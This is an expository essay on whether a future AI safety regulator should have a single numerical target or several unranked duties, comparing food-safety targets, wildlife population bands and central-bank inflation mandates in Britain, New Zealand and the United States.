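# One goal or several: designing the mandate of an AI safety regulator

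## What a regulator's mandate is, and the choice between one goal and several

A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry or an activity. Its mandate is what the law, or an instruction from the government, requires it to achieve. Its powers are the acts that the law permits, such as inspecting a factory, fining a company or refusing a licence. A legislature that founds a regulator has to settle both. Broadly, it can write the mandate as a single measurable goal, as many governments do when they tell a central bank to hold inflation near a stated number, or it can list several duties and leave the regulator to balance them. Legislators now face that choice for artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

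A proposal can specify a regulator's powers in detail but leave its mandate almost undefined. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) sketched an American AI regulator in sixteen notes, which he called preliminary and incomplete. His commission could investigate, make rules, demand reports from companies, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. None of the notes states an outcome that the commission must bring about; the closest is a suggestion that it might generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. Two commissions with these powers could do very different work. One required by statute to prevent mass-casualty attacks would spend its time testing models for biological and cyber risks, while one required to protect consumers might hardly look at those risks.

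### What a mandate does

The British government, for example, set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000 to protect public health from food risks. According to a notice that Just Food published in the Agency's first year, the Agency's target was to cut foodborne disease by 20% by April 2006.

The number affected where the Agency put its effort. With a little over a year to go, according to FoodNavigator's *FSA targets poultry sector to cut foodborne illness* (2005), the Agency concentrated on poultry producers to help it reach the 20%. (Poultry would probably have had some of its attention anyway, because the Agency had also promised to halve salmonella contamination in British retail chicken.)

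The target gave legislators and auditors a standard to hold the Agency to. In April 2002 a Member of Parliament, Mr Bercow, asked what baseline the Agency was using for its 20% target, and the minister's reply in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, gives the exact figure. Another member, Mrs Calton, later asked for the latest results against the target. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) set out the Agency's performance against its stated aims, which included cutting illness and measurably raising public confidence. Courts need a standard too. Sunstein would let judges review his commission's rules and penalties, and a judge who reviews a rule will usually want to know what purpose the legislature meant it to serve, which is harder to determine if the legislature worded that purpose loosely.

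A specific target also gives the public a clearer idea of what to expect than a promise of "safe food" would, though the promise would sound better. Anyone who read the Agency's target knew roughly what it hoped to deliver and by when, and could work out that about four-fifths of the illness would still be there in 2006 if everything went to plan.

### Objective, target, band, instrument and proxy measure

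An *objective* is an outcome that an agency must pursue. The Food Standards Agency's objective was to protect public health from food risks. This objective had no number or end date, so the Agency could never declare it complete. A *target* is a number attached to an objective, against which others judge the agency. The Agency's target was the 20% cut by April 2006.

Nobody can count every case of food poisoning, so the Agency used laboratory reports as a *proxy measure*, a countable stand-in for an outcome that can't be measured directly. Hansard's *Food Safety* names the five bacteria that counted (Salmonella, Campylobacter, E. coli O157, Listeria and Clostridium perfringens), and the Agency left out infections reportedly caught abroad. In 2002 the minister gave the baseline as 65,209 reports. The notice in Just Food put the number of people who suffered food poisoning at up to 4.5 million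 a year. If that upper figure is roughly right, there were about seventy illnesses for each laboratory report. When the reports later fell, the Agency estimated that the fall represented 1.5 million fewer cases over five years, according to Poultry World's *Dramatic drop in UK foodborne disease cases*, but the target did not depend on that estimate.

A proxy that captures one case in seventy can be a good guide only if it always captures about the same share and kind of case, and this one doesn't quite do that. People with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor and give a sample than people with mild ones, as the Food Standards Agency has pointed out, so the count leans towards the worst cases. It can also change for reasons unrelated to food regulation. Reported infections fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which would have made a regulator with a target in force at the time look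 very successful. The Agency thought some of the fall might have come from changes such as people washing their hands more and no longer holding weddings.

An *instrument* is something the agency can set or do directly. *Reducing foodborne disease* (Hilton, 2002) describes how the Agency could act against Campylobacter by promoting a standard method of hazard control in all food businesses, planning better hygiene in commercial and home kitchens, and running a media campaign about cooking and handling food. These instruments affect the target through other people's behaviour. A business has to adopt the method and its staff have to follow it before fewer customers fall ill and fewer samples arrive at the laboratory. The Agency is therefore accountable for a result it can influence only indirectly.

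The last term is the *band*, the range around a number, or between two numbers, within which an agency counts as meeting its target. The food target had no band. In 2005, the last full calendar year before the deadline, laboratory reports were 19.2% below the 2000 baseline, according to The Poultry Site's *UK foodborne disease cases fall by 19 per cent* (2006). Read strictly, that result missed the 20% target. But in such a noisy count, a gap of 0.8 percentage points is weak evidence of whether the Agency did its job, and with a band of one percentage point either side, the same result would have met the target.

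Wildlife managers in Wyoming do use a band. The Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Population Objective Change* gives a target of 10,000 for one herd of mule deer, plus or minus 20%, so any population from 8,000 to 12,000 is acceptable. (The department calls the target an "objective".) Wyoming Wildlife (2024) gives two reasons for the allowance. Herds grow and shrink from year to year with the weather, disease and the success of hunters, and the methods for estimating their size have a margin of error. The department's main instrument is the hunting season, whose rules it adjusts in each area to move the herd towards its target.

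The deer band also differs from the food target in having two limits. The Wyoming department fails if it has too few deer or too many, whereas the Agency could miss only by having too much food poisoning, because less is always better. The band is also wide enough that a herd could shrink by a third, from 12,000 animals to 8,000, without the department missing its target. Whoever sets a band decides how much change to tolerate, and noise in the measurements can justify only part of that tolerance.

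### Why the question is live for AI, and what "AI safety" covers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office already test or oversee frontier models. Three bills before the US Congress, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Two other bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, a plan that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examine in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

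The wording of a mandate is still open, so this is a good time to debate it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an opening for legislation when Democrats take over Congress in 2027, but also a president who has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. The sponsors of the SAFE AI bill published their outline in November 2026, and one of them, Don Beyer, said then that they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

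A mandate simply to "ensure AI safety" would leave the new body's goal unclear, because specialists use the phrase for different things. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four senses: alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended; testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities; engineering deployed systems to work reliably; and designing the institutions that govern frontier development. An agency guided only by the phrase could pick any of these and claim to be obeying the law.

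Wallsten's four senses are kinds of work, and agreeing on one would not settle which harms the work should prevent. The current texts and their critics differ widely on that question. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has shared a narrow draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A hiring system that rejected qualified applicants because of their race would not be covered, however many people it affected. Jacobs spoke more loosely of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security.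 Nguyen and colleagues go further and name jobs, privacy and inequality as concerns that the public would want a new body to examine. A mandate therefore has to say which harms it covers, or the agency's first director will decide.

### Two drafts

Two short drafts will make the choice concrete. Both are illustrations, invented for the purpose of comparison, and neither is a proposal. The narrow draft reads:

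> Hold the yearly gain of the best AI model on a published capability index between 6 and 10 points.

The broad draft reads:

> Protect the public from serious harm from AI, protect fundamental rights, support innovation and competition, and contribute to national security.

A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines an AI model's results on many tests into a single score. Suppose the best model in the world scores 170 at the start of the year. Under the narrow draft, the regulator succeeds if the best model a year later scores from 176 to 180. It fails if that model scores 183 or 174, because this band, like the one for the deer, has a floor as well as a ceiling. A regulator that stopped progress altogether would therefore also be in breach.

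The narrow draft consists of a target and a band, as defined above. It also has a proxy measure, since a score on a set of tests stands in for how fast AI systems are gaining abilities that people may not be ready for, which is harder to observe. It doesn't state its objective, and a careful drafter would add one. One piece of real legislation loosely resembles the draft. The SAFE AI bill, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it, would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within bounds, but it would not make a number the test of CAISI's own performance.

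The broad draft contains only objectives, with no numbers or dates, and does not rank its duties. If a new model would help small firms compete but also make cyberattacks easier, the regulator has to weigh the two effects with no instruction about which should take priority.

One draft sets a single goal with a numerical target, and the other sets several goals without one. The number of goals and the use of numerical targets are separate choices. The Food Standards Agency began with one general objective and then acquired several numerical targets under it, for illness overall and for salmonella in chicken. A legislature could also give an AI regulator one goal in plain words, such as preventing mass-casualty attacks, without an index. So rejecting the 6-to-10-point band doesn't necessarily mean accepting four unranked duties, and the vagueness of the broad draft doesn't prove that a capability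 index is the right remedy.

Those who favour a broad mandate argue that people want an AI regulator to protect them from a range of harms that no single score can capture. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They add that the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled: models reach the top of the available tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and the systems change between measurements. Writing a number into law would therefore commit the regulator to a measure that may soon stop working. The food target shows that a total can hide a growing problem even when the counting is sound. Listeria cases almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, as The Poultry Site reported, while the sum of the five infections fell by nearly a fifth. Each reported case of Listeria counted the same as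 any other, so the target gave the Agency no particular reason to act on it. On this view, a legislature should name everything it cares about and trust the regulator to exercise judgement.

Those who favour a narrow mandate answer that outsiders cannot check a regulator's judgement. Under the broad draft, a regulator could approve a risky model in the name of innovation or block a harmless one in the name of public safety, and either decision would be within its mandate. Under the narrow draft, a legislator could check the result by subtracting one published score from another, much as Bercow and Calton needed only a baseline and the latest count. The regulator would have to explain any result outside the band, whatever it thought of its own performance. Companies could see a restriction coming as the year's gain neared 10 points, and a minister who wanted a favour for one of them would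 have to ask the regulator to publicly miss its target. Legislatures could check these claims against the long record of central banks, which in many countries have worked to a published inflation target for decades.

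## How inflation targeting works as a single-goal mandate

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise over a year. Under inflation targeting, a government gives its central bank an inflation target, and the bank sets interest rates to meet it. Britain adopted a target in October 1992, soon after New Zealand pioneered the idea, and in 1997 the government let the Bank of England decide interest rates. The British version is worth studying because the government restates the Bank's instructions every year and the Bank has to explain its larger misses in public. According to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026), the Bank told Members of Parliament that both practices are unusual abroad.

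### From the Chancellor's number to the Governor's letter

The Bank of England Act 1998 sets two objectives for monetary policy, which is the use of interest rates and related tools to influence spending and prices. The Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Parliament did not set a figure for price stability. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains that the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, must define it at least once a year. The Chancellor, the minister in charge of the Treasury, does so in a remit letter to the Bank.

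In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the Bank of England's inflation target at 2%, measured by the 12-month rise in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which tracks the prices of what households buy. He confirmed that the target applies at all times and is symmetric, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026), which means that inflation of 1% is as much of a miss as 3%.

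The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which is separate from the Bank, collects the prices and publishes the index each month, so the Bank cannot improve its result by changing how inflation is measured.

Interest rates take time to affect prices, so the Bank has to act on a forecast. In February 2026 it expected inflation of about 1.9% in the third quarter of the year. War in the Middle East then restricted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and by the end of April the forecast for the same quarter was 3.3%, as the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told the Chancellor. The outlook was so uncertain that the Bank dropped its usual central projection. Bailey (2026) explained in *Remaining anchored*, a speech in Reykjavík, that it had instead published three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them.

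The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) then vote on Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on commercial banks' deposits. A higher Bank Rate makes mortgages and business loans more expensive, so people and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. In April 2026 the Committee held the rate at 3.75%. The Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, cast the only vote for 4%, according to AJ Bell's *BoE head insists it is "not complacent" about tackling UK inflation*. The Committee raised the rate to 4% in November, according to the Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026). The Committee publishes minutes of its meetings, and every quarter the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives the analysis and forecasts behind its decisions.

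If inflation rises above 3% or falls below 1%, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists the required contents: why inflation moved, where it is heading, what the Committee is doing, when inflation should return to target, how the Committee has traded off inflation against output, and how this meets the government's objectives. The Bank publishes the letter with the minutes of the Committee's next meeting, to give members time to settle on a strategy. If inflation is still out of range three months later, the Governor writes again.

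The three-month rule led the Governor to write repeatedly in 2025. Bailey (2025) wrote in June to explain inflation of 3.5% in April. He wrote again in September, when the figure was 3.8%, and in December, when he reported 3.6% for October and 3.2% for November. Inflation of 3.0% in February 2026 was exactly one point over the target, so it did not require a letter, but the 3.3% recorded in March did. Rachel Reeves, then the Chancellor, replied on the day of the Governor's letter in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026). By August the rate was 3.1%, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026), and the Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September (the Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026)). The Governor must publicly explain a miss of more than one point, but he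 is not fined and does not automatically lose his job.

### The temptation to break a promise of low inflation

A government could announce a 2% target and set interest rates itself. Economists came to doubt such promises after Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published *Rules Rather than Discretion* in 1977. They described a problem now known as time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when it has to be carried out. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain declares that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses are built, protecting them is sensible, and anyone who foresees this will ignore the declaration and build.

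Inflation works in a similar way. Suppose workers and employers expect prices to rise by 2% and agree wages on that basis. The government then keeps interest rates low, and prices rise by 4%. Employers get more for their goods than they expected while wages stay as agreed, so they hire more people. When the wage agreements expire, workers ask for 4% to keep up. Employers lose their gain and employment falls back to its old level, but inflation is still 4%.

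Workers who understand the temptation will ask for 4% raises from the start. The government will then find it painful to deliver 2% inflation, because employers would be paying for inflation that never came and would cut jobs. In the formal model Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra employment, even though the government and the public both understand what is happening.

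One solution is to hand interest rates to an independent central bank, because central bankers have no election to win. Bailey called this arrangement a "commitment device" that reduces the incentive to break the promise under daily political pressure. But Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that real central bankers do not try to push employment above its sustainable level, so the model describes a temptation they don't have. If Blinder is right, the case for a strict target is weaker for an independent body than for an elected government.

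### The loss function

Economists usually write a central bank's task as a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, use one that, for a single period, comes to this:

L = (inflation − target)² + λ(output gap)²

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation. Squaring makes a miss of two points four times as bad as a miss of one, and makes a miss above as bad as a miss of the same size below. The bank tries to make L as small as it can.

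In an invented example, an energy shock would raise inflation from its 2% target to 5% if output stayed at its sustainable level. Each 1% of output below that level lowers inflation by half a point. If the output gap is x percent, negative when output is below its sustainable level, inflation misses its target by 3 + 0.5x points.

A bank with λ = 0 targets only inflation. It raises interest rates until x = −6, because 3 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. This returns inflation to 2% but causes a severe recession. A bank with λ = 0.5 minimises (3 + 0.5x)² + 0.5x² by choosing x = −2. It accepts inflation of 4% and a much milder downturn. The table shows how both choices, and a third option of leaving output unchanged, score under the second bank's formula.

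| Choice | Output gap | Inflation | L when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring inflation straight back to target (best if λ = 0) | −6% | 2% | 18 |
| Split the pain (best if λ = 0.5) | −2% | 4% | 6 |
| Keep output at its sustainable level | 0% | 5% | 9 |

Harrison and Waldron point out that the bank has to raise interest rates even in the last row. The shock leads people to expect more inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, and the economy would overheat if the bank did nothing.

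The same formula reproduces Barro and Gordon's trap when there is no shock and a government with λ = 0.5 wants output 2% above its sustainable level. If people expect 2% inflation and get it, the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. By letting inflation rise unexpectedly to about 2.7%, the government can lift output by about 1.3% and cut the loss to about 0.7, so it breaks its promise of 2% inflation. People learn to expect this, and their expectations rise until they reach 4%. The loss is then 6, and moving inflation a tenth of a point either way would raise it to 6.03. The government therefore has no reason to change inflation, although its loss is three times what it would have been if people had been able to trust its promise.

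Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, halving λ to 0.25 would lower inflation from 4% to 3% in normal times. But when the energy shock arrives, this banker would push output 3% below its sustainable level, where the public would have preferred 2%, and the loss by the public's own formula would be 6.75 instead of 6. That extra loss is small compared with the benefit of a full point less inflation. A banker with λ = 0 would cause the public a far larger loss in a bad year, as the top row of the table shows, so Rogoff argued for one who still gives output some weight.

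Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that a government could leave a central banker's preferences alone and instead write a contract that penalizes the banker, for example through lower pay, for every extra point of inflation. Because the penalty per point is the same in good years and bad, it cancels the steady temptation to inflate without changing how the banker responds to a shock. The British open letter is loosely similar, but it relies on embarrassment rather than a pay cut and applies to inflation that is too low as well as too high.

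### The second goal inside the target

The Bank of England considers output as well as inflation, as its remit tells it to. The remit warns that forcing inflation back to target after a shock may cause "undesirable volatility in output", and it allows the Committee to let inflation deviate from target for a time. Harrison and Waldron interpret this as an instruction to set λ, the weight on output, above zero. Economists call this "flexible" inflation targeting, and Bailey says that inflation targets around the world are of this kind.

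Inflation targeting, the standard example of a single-goal mandate, also weighs a second goal. UK law puts price stability first, with growth and employment "subject to that". In practice, this ranking holds firmly only over the long run. In the short run, the Monetary Policy Committee trades one goal against the other, and neither Parliament nor the Chancellor has set the rate at which it should do so. Harrison and Waldron call the remit an "incomplete contract" for this reason.

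Bailey defends the gap by arguing that the right weight, λ, depends on the shock. Between February and April 2026, petrol rose from 130 to about 157 pence a litre. No interest rate could have prevented that, and the jump might have dropped out of the annual inflation figure before a rise in Bank Rate took effect, so he would use a high λ for such direct effects. He would use a moderate λ for food and goods that cost more to make because energy is more expensive. If workers began to demand higher pay to keep up with prices, and firms raised prices again to cover the wages, he would use a low λ because inflation could then become entrenched.

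The argument is reasonable, but accepting it makes the Bank harder to check. Anyone can compare inflation of 3.3% with the 2% target, but nobody outside the Committee can observe λ, and economists go on revising their estimates of the output gap for years. Inflation of 4% could mean that the Bank had weighed a shock well or that it had misjudged one. In *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor*, the economist Paul Ormerod argues that the Committee is protecting the real economy when it should be controlling inflation. He notes that inflation was below 2% in only one month of the past five years. That record could mean that the Bank had quietly given up on its target, or that it had pursued the target conscientiously through a series of upward shocks. A missed target shows that the Bank has something to explain, but the public still has to judge the explanation.

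### What the band is for

*Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (Lord, 2026) reports that the Canadian government and central bank renewed their agreement for five years in November 2026, with a target of 2% at the centre of a range from 1% to 3%. Britain also began with a range, of 1% to 4%, but moved to a single figure in 1995. Its present limits of 1% and 3% only mark the point at which the Governor must write to the Chancellor. Pill said that inflation a point above target "should be seen as problematic", which suggests that he would not count inflation at the upper limit as a success.

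Either arrangement allows for things the bank cannot control or see in time. Shocks such as the closure of a shipping route move prices within weeks. The bank's response takes much longer to work, so if it reacted to every monthly figure, it would often be tightening policy just as the problem faded. The figures are also imperfect because the ONS samples prices. A bank that had to hit exactly 2.0% every month would nearly always fail, and the public would learn very little from its failures.

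The limits apply in both directions because inflation can do harm by being too high or too low. High inflation reduces the value of savings and of wages that are slow to adjust. When inflation is very low or negative, debts are harder to repay because incomes don't grow to cover them, and the central bank has less room to cut interest rates in a recession because it cannot take them far below zero. So the Bank of England, unlike the Food Standards Agency, cannot treat every fall in the measure it is judged on as progress.

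Choosing the band's width involves much guesswork. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that British inflation would be more than a point off target 40% to 60% of the time, according to ABC Money. The first open letter took ten years to arrive, but the Bank needed at least five between June 2025 and September 2026. The limits had not changed, but the shocks had become larger and more frequent. A drafter who sets a band from a few calm years of data will probably see more breaches than the data suggested.

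### Why one goal was defensible

Inflation targeting rests on conditions that made a single number a fair summary of what a central bank should do. The first is that people trust the number. An independent office publishes CPI every month, and it measures something that households recognise. Britain has changed the index once, in 2004, when 2% on CPI replaced 2.5% on the older RPIX, and the regime survived. Other economic goals have no equivalent measure. Alan Taylor, a member of the MPC, asked in *Getting the right directions* what counts as "low" unemployment and whether growth can be too high if it brings instability. If MPC members cannot settle such questions, a legislature will struggle to write the answers into a target.

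The bank also needs an instrument that affects inflation. The Bank of England uses Bank Rate, which works slowly and imperfectly, and since 2009 it has also bought and sold bonds. Inflation averaged 2.5% after the Bank gained its independence in 1997, against 7.3% over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of independence. Inflation was already low and stable from 1993, when ministers still set interest rates, and Harrison and Waldron note that difficult shocks were relatively rare until 2007.

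The remaining condition explains why employment could take second place. Most economists believe that monetary policy cannot raise employment in the long run. It can bring a boom forward or soften a recession, but the number of jobs ultimately depends on factors such as skills, technology and labour law. Bailey calls this view, the long-run neutrality of money, "widely held". If it is true, a central bank that aims only at inflation gives up no lasting gains in employment. Few regulators are in that position. An AI regulator that blocked a model or delayed one by a year could permanently change which companies survive and what the public can use, so a drafter cannot assume that pursuing a single target will do no lasting harm to other goals.

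Some economists dispute neutrality even for central banks. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that long recessions can permanently raise unemployment (hysteresis), for instance because people who stay out of work lose skills and contacts. George Akerlof, William Dickens and George Perry argued in 1996 that inflation close to zero keeps unemployment permanently higher, because employers rarely cut pay in cash terms and so need some inflation to lower real wages where demand has fallen. Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor found in *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy* (2020) that a rise in interest rates can depress output for more than a decade.

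These findings suggest that the harm from a recession can outlast it. If so, a central bank that drove output down by 6% to get inflation back to 2% might do damage that its inflation target doesn't measure, which strengthens the case for a λ well above zero, or for making employment a separate goal. The findings don't show that a central bank could create permanent jobs by tolerating high inflation, and the 1970s, when many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, are a strong reason to doubt it.

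## What central banks' records show about one goal and two

New Zealand has given the same central bank both kinds of mandate. Parliament gave the Reserve Bank of New Zealand a single goal in 1989, added a second in 2018 and removed it in 2023. This is the closest thing available to an experiment, although other things changed at the same time.

### New Zealand's changes of mandate

Annual inflation in New Zealand had run at around 10% to 15% since the early 1970s, well above the rate in its main trading partners, according to McDermott and Williams, two Reserve Bank officials. The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 told the Bank to pursue price stability and made the Governor solely responsible for it. A separate agreement between the Governor and the finance minister set the numerical target. The first agreement, in March 1990, gave the Bank until December 1992 to bring inflation to between 0% and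 2%.

The number was chosen casually. Roger Douglas, the finance minister who helped develop the policy, recalled in Reuters' *The mouse that roared* (2023), "I just announced it was gonna be 2%, and it sort of stuck." Inflation was down to about 2% from 1991, ahead of the deadline. The table lists the later changes, most of them taken from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*.

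| From | Inflation target | Place of output and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0–2% | Not an objective |
| 1996 | 0–3% | Not an objective |
| 2002 | 1–3% | Bank must avoid "unnecessary instability" in output |
| 2012 | 1–3%, aiming at 2% | As in 2002 |
| 2018–19 | As in 2012 | Employment becomes an objective beside inflation |
| December 2023 | As in 2012 | Bank must avoid unnecessary volatility in employment |

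The first band was hard to hold because it was only two percentage points wide and the Bank had about a year to correct a miss. The Bank sometimes had to let interest rates and the exchange rate swing more than it wanted. It now says the band was widened in 1996 to gain flexibility, but one of its senior officials of the time writes in Croaking Cassandra's *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016) that the change was part of a coalition deal between two parties, and that the Bank accepted the change but had not asked for it. He sums up the reason for the 2002 change as "politics".

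The 2002 change narrowed the inflation target band from three percentage points to two, as the Bank says, but it also raised the midpoint from 1.5% to 2%. The midpoint had been 1% in 1990. Adrian Orr, a commercial bank's economist who later became Governor, said in 2002 that the new target would make the Reserve Bank more popular rather than more admired. The NZ Herald reported that the money market barely reacted. Ministers could loosen the target even though the mandate stated it as a number, but they had to do so in public.

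In 2018 the finance minister, Grant Robertson, added the goal of supporting "maximum sustainable employment". His statement, which Digital Finance Analytics reproduced, conceded that the single focus on prices had "generally served New Zealand well". He argued that the economy and the practice of monetary policy had changed since 1989, and that the United States, Australia and Norway already had dual mandates. Employment got no target or band. The same reform gave a committee the decisions that the Governor had made alone, so it is hard to attribute any later change in the Bank's decisions to the new goal alone. In 2021 the government also told the committee to assess how its decisions affected house prices.

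### What the second goal did to decisions

In 2022, the Reserve Bank published its first review of its performance under the new law and found that its inflation and employment objectives "have not been in conflict" (ANZ, *RBNZ Formulation and Implementation of Monetary Policy Review*, 2022). The Bank judged that it had kept to its remit but should have raised interest rates earlier (Howard, *RBNZ gives itself two thumbs up*).

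By September 2025 the Bank was less sure that the goals had been compatible. Its chief economist, Paul Conway, said that faster rate rises could have brought inflation down sooner but might have conflicted with the employment mandate of the time, according to MPA's *RBNZ reports strong progress on post-COVID monetary policy reforms*. RNZ's *Reserve Bank could have responded quicker to tackle Covid inflation* (2025) describes the Bank as struggling between the two aims. The change of view can be explained by the different periods the two reviews covered. Much of the first dealt with years when low rates in a weak economy, or higher rates in a strong one, served both goals. The later review dealt with the period of rising rates, when every extra rise threatened jobs.

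The government then asked two outsiders, Athanasios Orphanides of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Archer, a former assistant governor of the Bank, to review the decisions of 2020 to 2022. They praised the Bank's first response to the pandemic but found that it had withdrawn its stimulus too slowly, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand review says COVID stimulus lasts too long* (2026). Inflation rose to 7.3% and unemployment fell to 3.2%, a level the reviewers considered unsustainable. The blogger Farrar (2026) relays their view in *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response* that the dual mandate had given the committee more discretion and encouraged it to care less about price stability. He concludes that the mandate contributed to the high inflation.

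The employment goal may have contributed to the overheating, but it cannot easily explain the worst of it. The law set the goal as maximum *sustainable* employment, so once unemployment had fallen below a sustainable level, a committee pursuing either that goal or the inflation target should have raised interest rates. The employment goal more plausibly influenced the earlier decisions, when the Bank still feared a long slump and had to choose how much stimulus to provide.

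The reviewers also found errors that a bank with one goal could have made just as easily. The Otago Daily Times' *Reserve Bank kept interest rates low too long, Covid-19 review finds* lists several. The committee discounted data that were better than expected and trusted forecasts that inflation would return to target. It also paid too little attention to the real interest rate (the rate adjusted for inflation), which kept falling even after the Bank began raising its official rate, because inflation was rising faster.

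A new government removed the employment objective on 20 December 2023, saying that giving priority to inflation would make the target more credible. The Bank had already raised its main rate to 5.5% by May of that year, and it did not raise it again before inflation returned to the 1–3% band. Scoop's *Strong Progress Made On Post-COVID-19 Recommendations For Monetary Policy* dates that return to September 2024. The change of mandate came too late to explain much of the fall in inflation.

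### The Federal Reserve's two goals

Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Economists usually call these three goals a dual mandate, because long-term interest rates tend to be moderate when inflation is low. The law sets no numerical targets and does not rank employment and prices. The Fed chose its own inflation goal of 2% in January 2012. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, argues that the Fed's statement that year was partly meant to put price stability first.

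In August 2020, after a decade in which inflation had mostly been below 2%, the Fed changed its strategy in two ways. It said it would aim for inflation averaging 2% over time, so a few years at 1.5% could justify a period at 2.5%, but it did not say how many years the average covered. It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, rather than "deviations" in either direction. This meant that very low unemployment was no longer a reason to raise rates before inflation appeared. In terms of the loss function, output above its sustainable level stopped counting as a loss.

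The Fed kept its main rate near zero until March 2022, by which time consumer prices were rising by about 8% a year. Hetzel blames the Fed's 2020 strategy for discouraging early rate rises. He also thinks the Fed misread the labour market, since much of the unemployment in the pandemic came from temporary layoffs, such as those of restaurant workers, and did little to hold prices down. So he criticises both the Fed's goals and how it judged the economy.

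The Fed dropped both the averaging and the shortfalls language in August 2025. Hetzel objects that the Fed still did not promise to act before inflation appeared. In his account, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, treated 2% inflation and low unemployment as independent aims and decided at each meeting which needed more attention. The Fed cut rates three times in 2025 to support the labour market, although underlying inflation was still closer to 3% than to 2%. Hetzel complains that Congress has no objective way to assess such choices. He would prefer the Fed to publish a rule for setting rates. That is a separate matter from how many goals it has, because a central bank with one goal and wide discretion would be open to much the same complaint.

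The Fed's framework was in dispute again in 2026. Kevin Warsh, who was awaiting confirmation as the next chairman when Hetzel wrote, had called for "more robust frameworks" after the Fed's recent mistakes. But he had also argued that a central bank with a large role in the financial system should not tie its policy to a single, rigid inflation number. His position is unusual because he judges the Fed's record on inflation harshly but doubts the remedy economists most often propose.

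### Inflation after 2021

If a second goal makes central banks softer on inflation, then after the pandemic two-goal banks should have raised rates later than one-goal banks and had higher inflation. The table compares six central banks. The four with two goals are New Zealand's and those in the countries that Robertson named as models. The inflation figures are the highest annual rises in consumer prices during 2022.

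| Central bank | Main goals at the time | First rate rise | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Two | September 2021 | 7.5% |
| New Zealand | Two | October 2021 | 7.3% |
| Britain | One | December 2021 | 11.1% |
| United States | Two | March 2022 | 9.1% |
| Australia | Two | May 2022 | 7.8% |
| Euro area | One | July 2022 | 10.6% |

Inflation peaked at an average of 7.9% for the two-goal banks and 10.9% for the other two, and the first two banks to raise rates both had two goals. The theory predicts the opposite, but these figures don't show that an employment goal lowers inflation. Britain and the euro area depended heavily on imported gas, whose price soared when Russia cut supplies, while Norway exports gas. Governments also spent very different amounts during the pandemic. Statistical offices measure housing costs differently, and the Fed's own target uses a different index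 from the one in the table.

Six cases are too few to adjust for all this, and the division into two groups is doubtful. Canada, where inflation peaked at 8.1%, fits neither group neatly, because its 2021 agreement put inflation first but also asked the central bank to support employment. The Bank of England's remit lets it consider output as well as inflation. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the claim that a second goal was the main cause of the inflation, since countries without one had the same problem.

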